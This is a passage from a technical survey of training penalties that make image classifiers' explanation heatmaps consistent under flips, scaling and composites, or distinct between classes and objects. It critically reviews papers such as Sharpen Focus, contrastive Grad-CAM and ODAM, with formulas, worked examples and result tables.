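Flipping twice restores the original, so $\bar g(T(I))=T(\bar g(I))$ for any network. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, uses a related filter over small transformations to remove patterns that come from the architecture. Filtering makes the map cleaner without changing the network. The penalties discussed next change the network's parameters, in the hope that its predictions will depend on the same part of an object wherever that part appears.

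### Penalising the difference between two heatmaps

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, found that heatmaps were inconsistent under flipping even after training with flipped copies. They therefore added the equivariance condition to the loss. Their network has two branches with shared weights, one for the original image and one for the transformed image. The training loss is

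$$\ell=\ell_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{heatmap}}$$

The second term is the mean squared difference between $T(g(I))$ and $g(T(I))$ over all images, labels and heatmap cells. After training, only one branch is needed.

The heatmaps come from class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It works on networks that average each channel over the grid and then combine the averages with one weight $W_{jk}$ per label $j$ and channel $k$. CAM applies the same weights before the averaging:

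$$M_j(m,n)=\sum_k W_{jk}F_k(m,n)$$

Here $F_k(m,n)$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $(m,n)$. The class score is the average of $M_j$, plus any constant that the last layer adds, as in the three-cell example. CAM requires no gradients, so this penalty avoids double backpropagation. Scaling an image changes the size of the grid, for instance from 7 by 7 to 6 by 6, so the program enlarges both heatmaps to 42 by 42 before comparing them.

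Guo and colleagues call this an "indirect way" to improve heatmaps and give two reasons for choosing it. Marking the relevant region for every label in a large image collection is very laborious, and for some labels the region is ill-defined. For example, annotators may disagree about which pixels show that a person is between 18 and 60 years old. The loss only penalizes heatmaps that move incorrectly when the image is transformed, so it does not guarantee that they highlight the right region in the original image.

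Their most detailed tests used WIDER Attribute, which contains 57,524 outlined people labeled for 14 attributes such as hats, jeans and sunglasses. The score is mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks images with a label above images without it. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 83.4%.

| Transformation | Augmentation only | With the heatmap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 32 pixels | 83.7% | 83.9% |
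| Rotation by 90° | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Shrinking from 224 to 192 pixels | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Horizontal flip | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Flip and shrinking | not reported | 86.8% |

Guo and colleagues trained the augmentation-only networks in the same two-branch set-up and removed only the heatmap term, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty well. The penalty helped little with shifts, which convolutional networks already handle well. For flips, every value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 20 gave between 85.0% and 86.3%, so the gain did not depend on careful tuning. The penalty helped most with attributes that had lower precision without it. With flips and shrinking combined, precision rose from 70.8% to 76.9% for sunglasses, but only from 95.0% to 96.2% for long sleeves.

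Another comparison suggests that much of the gain came from making the two branches agree, even when the agreement wasn't on heatmaps. Matching heatmaps raised the flip score from 84.2% to 86.3%. When Guo and colleagues required matching label predictions instead, the score rose to 85.4%, more than half of that improvement. Requiring the channels of the last convolutional layer to match gave 85.1%. Matching heatmaps scored highest, but only by about one percentage point, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

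The penalty also improved results on two other datasets. On PA-100K, which contains 100,000 pedestrian images, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 85.86% to 87.59%. On MS-COCO, which contains everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, mean average precision rose from 74.9% to 77.5% with ResNet-101. Guo and colleagues did not test the same transformations as augmentation alone on these datasets. However, other researchers trained a ResNet-101 on MS-COCO with several augmentations and it scored 75.2%, so augmentation probably explains only a small part of the MS-COCO gain.

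On WIDER Attribute, the measured difference between heatmaps under flipping fell from 93.23 to 2.85. This drop doesn't show how the heatmaps became consistent, because a perfectly even heatmap is also consistent under every flip. Such a heatmap can still have any average value, and therefore produce any class score.

### Memorising both copies

A network can also satisfy the condition by memorising pairs of images. *Learn From All* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses mirrored images to reduce the harm from wrong labels in facial-expression datasets. In one of its examples, a network had memorised the wrong label "sad" for a surprised face by relying on the frown and ignoring the open mouth. Such a network may still predict the true expression on a mirrored copy. The method therefore applies the label only to the original image and penalises differences between its heatmaps and those of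 the mirrored copy, which should differ if the network memorises the wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on RAF-DB, a collection of face photographs with seven expressions, after making 30% of the training labels wrong. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 75.50% of the test images correctly. The heatmap penalty alone raised this to 76.26%. They attribute the small gain to the network gradually memorising the mirrored heatmaps as well.

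To address this, they blanked out a random part of each image before mirroring it, so that every pass through the data produced a new pair. Accuracy then rose to 84.42%. Blanking without the penalty gave 78.10%, and applying the wrong labels to both copies gave 78.29%, so the method needs all three components. Rotation worked less well than mirroring on these mostly upright faces, reaching 78.23%.

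### Composite images

Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, use a different transformation, in which they surround the image with unrelated pictures. For a photograph of a keyboard, the program does the following:

1. It computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for "keyboard" on the original photograph and scales it to sum to 1.
2. It picks three photographs from other classes and places all four at random in a two-by-two grid.
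3. It builds a target heatmap with the original heatmap in the keyboard's quadrant and zeros in the other three.
4. It computes the "keyboard" heatmap of the whole grid, also scaled to sum to 1, and penalises the sum of absolute differences from the target.

If 20% of the grid's heatmap falls on the unrelated pictures, the penalty is at least 0.4. The three quadrants with those pictures contribute 0.2 because their target is zero, and the keyboard's quadrant contributes at least another 0.2 because its total is too low.

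On ImageNet, the share of the heatmap on unrelated pictures fell from 21.48% to 7.43% with ResNet-50. Content Heatmap, the share inside the object's box, rose from 54.78% to 59.42%, but accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.40%. On MS-COCO, the share on unrelated pictures fell only from 29.27% to 28.35% with ResNet-18, and classification improved slightly. The penalty was probably too weak there, since $\lambda$ was 1 instead of 25.

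Changing the architecture sometimes improved localisation more than the penalty did. Pillai and Pirsiavash replaced the averaging step near the end of ResNet-18 with one that keeps only each channel's maximum. Without the penalty, this raised Content Heatmap on ImageNet from 54.36% to 62.89%, while the penalty alone raised it to 57.73%. But the share on unrelated pictures also rose, from 24.35% to 38.96%, and the change did not improve Content Heatmap on ResNet-50.

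The paper's motivating example is a classifier that recognises fish by the hands holding them. The composite image only partly addresses this problem, because a hand in the fish photograph stays beside the fish, and if the original heatmap covers the hand, the target heatmap does too. The penalty can discourage reliance on hands only when one of the other three pictures also contains hands and the "fish" heatmap highlights them.

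### Contrastive Grad-CAM consistency

Pillai and colleagues returned to ordinary transformations and dealt with the problem of even heatmaps directly. Their loss rewards an image's two heatmaps for resembling each other more than they resemble the heatmaps of other images. For image $x_i$ in a batch of $n$, it is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

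- $T_i$ is a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping, drawn separately for each image.
- $T_i(g(x_i))$ is the transformed heatmap of the original image, and $g(T_i(x_i))$ is the heatmap of the transformed image. Together they form the positive pair.
- The heatmaps $g(T_j(x_j))$ of the other images are the negatives.
- $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two heatmaps and ignores their overall size.
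- The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Both heatmaps in a positive pair explain the network's top predicted class for the original image, so this loss needs no labels. The program adds it, weighted by $\lambda$, to the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a batch has three images, the positive pair has similarity 0.9, and the similarity to each negative is 0.3. The loss is $-\log\big(e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+2e^{0.6})\big)$, or about 0.47. If every heatmap is uniform, all similarities are 1 and the loss is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Without the negatives, uniform heatmaps would match perfectly and receive no penalty.

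Pillai and colleagues tested this by training a version that penalised only the squared difference within each positive pair. The table shows the ImageNet results.

| Training | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 Content Heatmap | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 Content Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.76% | 54.47% | 76.13% | 54.77% |
| Composite images | 67.74% | 57.73% | 74.40% | 59.42% |
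| Contrastive, with negatives | 66.37% | 65.83% | 74.60% | 71.75% |
| Without negatives | 67.00% | 44.08% | 74.80% | 39.84% |

Without negatives, the heatmaps spread across the whole picture and localisation became worse than with ordinary training. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without negatives, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. The same thing happened on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where Content Heatmap was 38.46% without negatives, 53.60% with ordinary training and 72.32% with negatives.

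The contrastive loss on new images measures more directly what the training achieved. In batches of 32, completely even heatmaps give a loss of $\log 32$, or 3.47. Since Grad-CAM values are never negative, the lowest possible loss is about 1.65, which requires a perfect match between the positive pair and no overlap with any negative. Training with the penalty reduced the loss from 3.15, for the ordinary ResNet-50, to 2.64. The heatmaps became more consistent and more specific to their images, but the loss was still far above the minimum.

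That ideal isn't quite right either, because the negatives are random images. If two photographs both have a dog in the middle, their heatmaps should be similar, but the loss pushes them apart. This may favour small, distinctive regions over whole objects. Pillai and colleagues consider that desirable, because a network needs only the most distinctive parts to recognise an object. For a red-headed woodpecker, the heatmap moved from the whole bird to its head. In a less successful case, the heatmap for the class "dogsled" moved from the sled to the dog.

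Localisation also improved on UnRel, a collection of images of unusual scenes, such as a person riding a giraffe. On 28 of its object classes, Content Heatmap rose from 51.66% to 74.20%, although accuracy fell from 40.66% to 38.25%.

The effect of $\lambda$ was irregular for ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.76% | 66.97% | 66.90% | 65.14% | 66.37% | 65.89% |
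| Content Heatmap | 54.47% | 56.18% | 61.97% | 66.19% | 65.83% | 52.60% |

At $\lambda=2$, localisation was worse than without the penalty, which Pillai and colleagues attribute to applying a strong penalty to noisy heatmaps. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points at the smallest $\lambda$, then by only about one more point as $\lambda$ grew 200-fold. We would expect a more gradual decline if the penalty's strength were the only cause, so some other difference between the training runs may have contributed.

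### Better accuracy with fine distinctions and few examples

The same penalty improved accuracy on image collections with similar classes, such as bird species or aircraft models. Pillai and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on each collection. Each cell shows accuracy without the penalty, then with it.

| Training images per class | Birds | Aircraft | Cars | Flowers |
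|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% → 15.8% | 7.7% → 8.0% | 6.1% → 6.5% | 52.1% → 53.3% |
| 5 | 51.7% → 55.2% | 25.7% → 26.9% | 34.3% → 36.9% | 85.6% → 85.8% |
| 10 | 66.4% → 68.4% | 41.4% → 42.9% | 61.1% → 63.0% | 93.2% → 93.4% |
| All | 80.1% → 81.5% | 83.7% → 85.7% | 89.7% → 90.3% | 96.1% → 96.2% |

The penalised network was more accurate in every case, though several gains are tiny. The results for 1, 5 and 10 images per class are more reliable than the full-data results because they average 20 random selections of training images rather than three runs. Pillai and colleagues think the negatives help by concentrating heatmaps on the parts that distinguish similar classes. But accuracy can improve without better localisation. With five images per class of car, accuracy rose by 2.6 points while Content Heatmap fell from 64.08% to 62.13%.

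### Using images without labels

The contrastive penalty needs no labels, so it can use images that cross-entropy cannot. Pillai and colleagues started from a network pretrained without labels, kept the labels of 1% of the ImageNet training images, and applied only the heatmap penalty to the rest. Accuracy rose from 54.00% to 55.18%, and Content Heatmap from 46.08% to 46.76%. These gains are small given that the penalty used the other 99% of the images, perhaps because the heatmaps of a network trained with so few labels often explain the wrong class.

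*Explanation Consistency Training* (Han, Tu and Li, 2021) also penalises changes in explanations on unlabelled data. For images, it alters the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted class's score, and requires the input gradient to stay the same. This is a stability penalty, but the framework can also include rotation or scaling if the program applies the same operation to the explanation. The paper compares this method with virtual adversarial training, which penalises changes in the output instead. The table gives accuracy over five random selections of labelled images, with standard deviations.

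| Training | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 labels | MNIST, 100 labels | MNIST, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 68.90 ± 1.97% | 81.10 ± 0.79% | 87.74 ± 1.46% | 96.07 ± 0.23% |
| Stable outputs | 71.89 ± 1.41% | 82.58 ± 0.73% | 88.61 ± 0.80% | 96.64 ± 0.28% |
| Stable explanations | 72.37 ± 1.34% | 82.92 ± 0.59% | 89.39 ± 1.24% | 96.38 ± 0.15% |

Training with either penalty gave better results than training on labelled images alone, but the results for the two penalties differed by less than one percentage point. Han and colleagues argue that stable explanations generally guarantee stable outputs, but that stable outputs do not guarantee stable explanations. A linear model is a counterexample to the first claim, because its gradient explanations are perfectly stable but its output changes with the input.

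The penalty made more difference in a text experiment with a deliberate shortcut. The task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using 100 labelled and 17,529 unlabelled texts. Most of the surgeons in the training data were men, so gender predicted the label. The explanations were the weights that a simple attention layer gives to each word. Han and colleagues randomly replaced the highest-weighted words with others from the same text and penalised changes in the weights. They tested the models on ordinary biographies and on copies with neutral words in place of gendered ones such as "he" and "hers".

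| Training | Ordinary test texts | Gender words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts only | 92.64 ± 1.99% | 72.68 ± 3.56% |
| Stable outputs | 74.94 ± 2.56% | 74.31 ± 2.72% |
| Stable explanations | 94.00 ± 0.99% | 77.76 ± 3.07% |
| Both | 89.38 ± 2.82% | 79.94 ± 2.48% |

The explanation penalty improved accuracy without gender words by about five points, although nobody specified that gender was irrelevant. A likely reason is that if a model gives most of its weight to "he", the program often replaces that word, which forces the weights to change and triggers the penalty. Spreading the weight over more words avoids this. The model still relied on the shortcut, as accuracy fell by 16 points when Han and colleagues replaced the gender words.

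### Matching a search for evidence

Two matching heatmaps prove little if neither reflects what drives the prediction. Jiao and colleagues therefore replaced Grad-CAM with a search that hides parts of the image and measures the effect on the network's output. The search works as follows:

1. The program divides the image into 16 regions and starts with a black picture.
2. It tries revealing each of up to four candidate regions and scores the result.
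3. It keeps the region with the highest score, then repeats step 2.
4. It stops when the visible regions alone give the predicted class a probability of at least 0.7.

The score has three parts: the probability of the predicted class when only the chosen regions are visible, one minus its probability when only those regions are hidden, and a measure of the network's confidence. Suppose the probability is 0.4 when only region A is visible and 0.5 when only A is hidden. For region B, the corresponding probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. If we ignore the confidence term, A scores $0.4+0.5=0.9$ and B scores $0.3+0.8=1.1$, so the search chooses B first.

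This produces an ordered list of regions $r_1^*,\dots,r_k^*$. The program transforms the image, for example by flipping it, and moves the regions on the list accordingly. It then trains the network so that a search on the transformed image would choose the same regions in the same order. The ranking loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{r\in C_i}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+\delta\big)$$

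Here $q_i(r)$ is the score after adding region $r$ to the first $i-1$ regions on the list, $C_i$ contains the rival candidates at step $i$, and $M$ is the total number of comparisons. The loss is zero when each target region scores at least $\delta$ higher than all its rivals. With a margin of 0.1 and a target score of 1.5, a rival scoring 1.2 adds nothing and a rival scoring 1.45 adds 0.05.

A second loss makes the search stop at the same point. If $p_k$ is the probability of the class when all the target regions of the transformed image are visible, this loss is

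$$\mathcal L_{\text{stop}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7-p_k+\delta)$$

The scores come from the network's outputs on partly hidden images, so they are differentiable even though the choice of region is not. Computing them from outputs also lets the method avoid second-order gradients.

A poor search result would be a bad target, so the two losses apply only if the network classifies the original image correctly and with high confidence, and the chosen regions cover a small enough area. Other images contribute only to the classification loss. The method needs no marked regions, but it needs class labels to check that the classification is correct.

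Jiao and colleagues tested two sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Stability here is the overlap between the regions chosen before and after a flip, divided by their combined area, with a deduction if that area is very large.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ordinary | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
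| ViT-B, composite images | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| ViT-B, contrastive heatmaps | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| ViT-B, region search | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 92.18% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L, composite images | 89.78% | 0.15 | 0.391 | 0.086 |
| ViT-L, contrastive heatmaps | 90.08% | 0.13 | 0.386 | 0.126 |
| ViT-L, region search | 91.91% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

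The region search gave the best explanation scores for both networks, with little loss of accuracy. But even the best stability score was low. If the search chose five of the 16 regions before the flip and five afterwards, with two in common, the score would be 2/8, or 0.25.

The comparison also favours the new method because all three explanation measures use the same region search that it trains on, whereas the other two methods trained on gradient-based heatmaps. The insertion test starts from a black picture, and the stopping loss trains the network to give a high probability to partly black pictures. Some of the improvement on the insertion test may therefore come from training the network to recognise incomplete images. A network trained on images with randomly hidden regions would be a useful control, but Jiao and colleagues do not report one.

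The scoring rule matters a lot. When they searched using only the probability from the visible regions, stability fell to 0.09 and the insertion score to 0.278, both worse than with ordinary training. Using only the other two parts of the score gave a stability of 0.26 and an insertion score of 0.666, close to the full method. The value of $\lambda$ mattered less. Setting $\lambda=0.01$ gave a stability of 0.29 and an insertion score of 0.705, slightly better than the main setting of 0.1.

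The manuscript is still a draft and contains a note about a metric name that needs checking. The ImageNet-100 figures in its abstract agree with its main results table, but other numbers conflict. For what appears to be the same trained ViT-B, three tables give the average area of the chosen regions as 31.04%, 37.03% and 24.48%, compared with 55.01% after ordinary training.

Training models to give more consistent explanations made their predictions only slightly more robust to the same kinds of transformation, as measured by accuracy. On the full ImageNet, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.12. For ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, the average gain was 0.33 points, but accuracy fell slightly on cropped and rotated images. Jiao and colleagues also claim improvements across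 all four transformations for ViT-B, but the table they cite has no separate results for those transformations.

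## Explanations that differ between classes

Class separation compares two heatmaps of a single image, one for the correct class and one for a wrong class that the network scores highly. In *Sharpen Focus*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced a penalty on the overlap between the two. The penalties described earlier compare a heatmap with another of the same class, or with the heatmaps of other images.

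They started with ImageNet photographs that VGG-19 had misclassified and drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for the network's top five predictions. The map for the true class was reasonably well placed but largely overlapped the map for the wrong prediction. In another example, an ordinary network's maps for "treadmill", "basketball hoop" and "tripod" all covered the middle of the same picture. They argue that such errors come from patterns that confuse the network across classes, so training it to use different regions for different classes should make it more accurate.

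The examples don't establish that overlap causes the errors. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the maps overlap on images that the network classifies correctly, and overlap can also come from the explanation method. *CASE* (2025) shows that Grad-CAM can produce nearly identical maps for a network's top two labels even when the labels are unrelated. CASE reduces the overlap by changing the explanation method, without retraining the network. Errors can also come from ambiguous labels, which is how Selvaraju and colleagues explained some of VGG-16's mistakes on ImageNet after comparing maps for the true and predicted classes.

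### The separation loss

For each training image, the program picks the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability. If the network misclassifies the image, this is its prediction. Otherwise it is the runner-up. The program then computes a heatmap $A^T$ for the true class and a heatmap $A^C$ for the confusing class, and penalises their overlap:

$$L_{\text{sep}}=\frac{2\sum_{ij}\min(A^T_{ij},A^C_{ij})\,M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(A^T_{ij}+A^C_{ij})}$$

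$M$ is a mask, explained below. Suppose the mask is 1 everywhere and the two-cell maps are (0.8, 0.2) for the true class and (0.6, 0.4) for the confusing class. The smaller values in each cell are 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, and all four values add up to 2, so the loss is 2 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.8. If the confusing class has the map (0.1, 0.9) instead, the smaller values are 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss falls to 0.3. Identical maps give a loss of 1, and maps that don't overlap give 0.

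The mask limits the penalty to the object, or at least to the region that the network treats as the object:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(A^T_{ij}-0.55\max A^T)}}$$

Here $A^T$ is the true class's map in the last convolutional layer. Cells well above 55% of its highest value get a mask value near 1, and cells well below get a value near 0. The step between them is steep but smooth, which keeps the loss differentiable. In the example, the threshold is 0.44, so the second cell drops out of the numerator and the two losses become 0.6 and 0.1. The loss therefore doesn't penalize heat from the confusing class that falls outside the mask, and a network can move this heat onto the background without penalty.

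The loss also depends on the strength of the two maps. If the confusing class has the same map as the true class but at a tenth of the strength, the loss is 2 × 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.18, even though both maps highlight the same place. Rescaling each map before the comparison, as Erion and colleagues did for their smoothness penalty, would prevent this, but the published formula doesn't include that step.

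### Using an earlier layer as well

Heatmaps from an earlier layer were easier to tell apart between classes. In a ResNet, the layer that Wang and colleagues chose also has twice the resolution of the last one. But its maps were noisier and covered more background. They therefore applied the separation loss to both layers and added a consistency loss to keep the earlier layer's map $A^{\text{in}}$ on the object:

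$$L_{\text{con}}=0.8-\frac{\sum_{ij}A^{\text{in}}_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}A^{\text{in}}_{ij}}$$

The fraction is the share of the earlier layer's heat that falls inside the mask. If 60% falls inside, the loss is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The constant 0.8 has no effect on training because its derivative is zero. The full objective is the sum of the classification loss, the two separation losses and the consistency loss, each with a weight of 1.

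This method needs class labels but no region annotations, because the mask comes from the network's own last-layer map. If that map highlights the wrong thing, training reinforces the mistake, as with the composite images.

Wang and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor performance on the earlier layer to how it weights channels. It averages the gradient over all cells, so negative gradients on the background can cancel positive ones on the object. A channel whose gradients in four cells are 3, −1, −1 and −1 gets a weight of 0, even though the class score depends strongly on it in the first cell. They set negative gradients to zero before summing, which gives this channel a total of 3. Grad-CAM++, another variant, shifted less between layers than Grad-CAM, but its weights require second and third derivatives, which would be too slow to compute at several layers in every training step.

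The new weights were tested separately by using heatmaps from an ordinary VGG-19 as rough cues for training a segmentation model. The model scored 57.97 with heatmaps made using the new weights, 56.65 with Grad-CAM and 51.70 with Grad-CAM++. The new heatmaps are therefore slightly better than Grad-CAM's at locating objects.

### Accuracy

The table shows accuracy with the full objective, using either Grad-CAM or the new channel weights. PASCAL VOC images can contain several of 20 kinds of object, so the score for that dataset is mean average precision.

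| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Separated, Grad-CAM | Separated, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes), ResNet-110 | 72.78% | 74.02% | 76.11% |
| Caltech-256 (objects), ResNet-18 | 80.01% | 80.28% | 81.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.51% | 69.84% | 69.90% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-50 | 81.7% | 85.45% | 86.2% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-101 | 82.5% | not reported | 86.5% |
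| PASCAL VOC 2012, ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 82.12% | 83.17% |

The abstract gives larger gains for three of the datasets. For birds, its 4.8 points compares a ResNet-101 trained with the penalty to an ordinary ResNet-50. When the network is the same, the gain is 4.5 points for ResNet-50 and 4.0 for ResNet-101. For ImageNet, the 0.92 points is the gain when predictions are averaged over ten crops of each test image, from 72.12% to 73.04%. With one crop, the gain was 0.39 points. For Caltech-256, the 1.64 points is the gain for VGG-19, while the ResNet-18 in the table gained 1.31.

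On PASCAL VOC, precision rose for all 20 kinds of object. It rose most for cows, from 57.41% to 71.12%, and by more than ten points for horses, which a network could plausibly confuse with cows. Precision for "person" was already 95.69% and rose by less than one point.

Wang and colleagues report a single result for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. They also cite earlier papers for the CIFAR-100 and bird baselines. They kept the same training settings, but small differences in the code could account for part of the gains. On CIFAR-100, stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training and does not involve heatmaps, did nearly as well, reaching 75.42% with the same ResNet-110.

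They tested the parts of the method on the bird images with ResNet-50, adding one loss at a time:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.70% |
| With separation in the earlier layer | 85.15% |
| With the consistency loss as well | 85.77% |
| With separation in the last layer as well | 86.20% |

Separation in the earlier layer accounts for 3.45 of the 4.5 points. Separation in the last layer, where the overlap that motivated the method appeared, contributed only 0.43 points when it was added at the end. That is about 25 of the 5,794 test images, and a different random starting point might produce as large a difference. Separating the true class from a randomly chosen class would have been a useful control, because it would show whether choosing the most confusing class matters.

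It is also unclear how far the heatmaps separated on new images. Wang and colleagues show examples where they did. On a picture of a cake, the ordinary network used the fruit and cream in the centre for both "cake" and "fried egg", and chose "fried egg". With the penalty, the "fried egg" map moved to the cream on the right and the network answered correctly. But their numerical measure of confusion uses class probabilities, not heatmaps. On the bird test images, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the true class's probability and its strongest rival's grew from 0.64 to 0.74 with the penalty. A more accurate network would usually show a larger gap whatever its heatmaps looked like.

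### When the evidence for two classes is in the same place

Explanations that differ between classes are easier for people to interpret, and researchers often use this difference as a measure of quality. For example, DFKI, a German AI research centre, says a map for "car" should highlight different regions from a map for "dog". Some of the measures it lists compare the most likely class with the least likely one. The separation loss instead compares the true class with its closest rival, and similar classes are the most likely to share evidence. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) found that a snow leopard's face supported both "snow leopard" and "tiger". *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) found that the maps for several dog breeds were almost the same in another network, Xception, although the network relied on the right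 animal to distinguish dogs from cats.

Suppose two bird species differ only in wing colour, which is red in one and blue in the other. A network has one channel for the wing's shape and another for red. On a photograph of the red species, both channels are 1 at the wing and 0 elsewhere. Shape counts towards both species with weight 1, and red counts towards only the red species, also with weight 1. The heatmap value at the wing is therefore 2 for the red species and 1 for the blue one. The network ranks the two species correctly and for the right reason, but the separation loss is still 2 × 1 / 3, or about 0.67.

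With Grad-CAM, training could remove this loss by giving red a weight of −1 for the blue species, which would lower that species' heatmap at the wing to 1 − 1 = 0. This would be an improvement, since a red wing is evidence against the blue species. But the new channel weights leave out negative gradients, so in the last layer of a ResNet, the blue species' map would stay at 1 and the loss at 0.67.

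The other ways of lowering the separation loss are less attractive. The network could stop using the wing's shape for these two species, though the shape may help rule out the other 198. It could also recognise the blue species by something away from the wing, such as its feet or the branch it sits on. If the feet are the same in both species, relying on them would make the network worse at telling the two apart, which would raise the classification loss while lowering the separation loss.

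Training can even lower the separation loss without changing any prediction. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. In a ResNet, each score is the sum of the cells in its last-layer Grad-CAM map before the ReLU, plus a constant. Suppose the maps for two classes are (8, 5) and (5, 6), which add up to 13 and 11. With the mask set to 1, the loss is 2 × 10 / 24, or about 0.83. If training subtracts (5, 5) from every class's map, the maps become (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss is 0. The sums are now 3 and 1, which still differ by 2, so the probabilities stay the same. The rise in accuracy shows that the penalty did more than this in practice, but a fall in overlap alone would not be enough to show it.

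Many species in the bird collection look alike, and accuracy still rose by at least four points, so shared evidence can't have been a serious problem on average. Accuracy could still have fallen for particular pairs of species, but Wang and colleagues do not break the results down by pair. A direct test would use pairs that differ in one known part, and measure how often the model confuses them and whether covering that part still changes the prediction.

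A penalty could instead allow shared regions and apply to the difference between the maps. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), which uses human annotations to train two-class classifiers, tries both approaches. One of its methods trains the wrong class's map to match an inverted copy of the true class's map, which rules out shared evidence. Another trains the difference between the two maps to match the region that people marked. This second method would allow the wing to appear in both maps as long as it was stronger in the true class's map.

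### Separating objects

It is more reasonable to assume separate evidence for different objects than for different classes. Object detectors draw a box around each object and label it, but in a crowd, the heatmap for one person often spreads onto the neighbours. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) presents a way to produce a heatmap for each detection and a training method, ODAM-Train, that separates the heatmaps of different objects. Grad-CAM highlights every person at once because it gives each channel one weight for the whole image, whereas ODAM gives each cell of each channel its own weight, taken from a slightly blurred gradient.

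A detector usually makes several predictions for the same object. For each object, ODAM-Train takes the heatmap $H$ of the prediction whose box fits best and compares it with the heatmaps of the other predictions, using cosine similarity:

- A heatmap $H'$ for the same object adds $-\log\cos(H,H')$ to the loss.
- A heatmap $H'$ for a different object adds $-\log(1-\cos(H,H'))$.

A similarity of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total if the two predictions concern the same object and 2.30 if they concern different ones. The program divides the total by the number of pairs and adds the result to the detector's ordinary loss. The method decides which predictions belong together using the annotated boxes that the detector already needs. It doesn't penalise heat outside a box.

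Zhao and Chan tested it on a detector called FCOS, with everyday scenes from MS-COCO and crowds from a dataset called CrowdHuman.

| Measure | Ordinary training | ODAM-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat on other objects, crowds (lower is better) | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Share of heat on other objects, everyday scenes (lower is better) | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Share of heat inside the object's box, crowds (higher is better) | 79.5% | 83.9% |
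| Deletion, everyday scenes (lower is better) | 72.68 | 74.45 |
| Insertion, everyday scenes (higher is better) | 50.33 | 46.66 |
| Detection precision, crowds (higher is better) | 87.8% | 87.5% |

The first two rows count only heat that falls on some object. The heatmaps separated more in crowds, where they had overlapped most, and detection precision hardly changed. Both faithfulness scores became slightly worse. Zhao and Chan describe this as a trade-off, because a map that shows only one object leaves out the context. If the detector still uses a neighbouring object as a clue, a map without that object is tidier but less accurate. However, deletion and insertion scores are hard to compare between two differently trained detectors, so the worse scores are only weak evidence of a loss in faithfulness.

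The separated maps were useful for removing duplicate detections. Detectors usually delete a box if it overlaps heavily with a more confident one, which in a crowd can remove the box of a real person standing behind another. Zhao and Chan keep such a box if its heatmap differs enough from the other one, and delete a box with little overlap if the heatmaps nearly match. With FCOS, the share of heavily overlapped people that the detector found rose from 61.6% to 75.1%. Most of this gain came from using heatmaps rather than from ODAM-Train, since the figure was already 72.1% without that training. With a second detector, Faster R-CNN, precision was slightly lower with ODAM-Train (88.1%) than without it (89.0%), but two other measures were better with it.

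### Separating successive models

Ross and colleagues applied separation to whole models. Besides their penalty on features that people mark as irrelevant, they proposed a version without annotations, called find-another-explanation:

1. The program trains a model in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, it marks the features whose input gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. This was often 2% to 5% of the features.
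3. It trains a new model with a penalty on input gradients at the marked positions.
4. It adds the new model's most important features to the marks and repeats step 3, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

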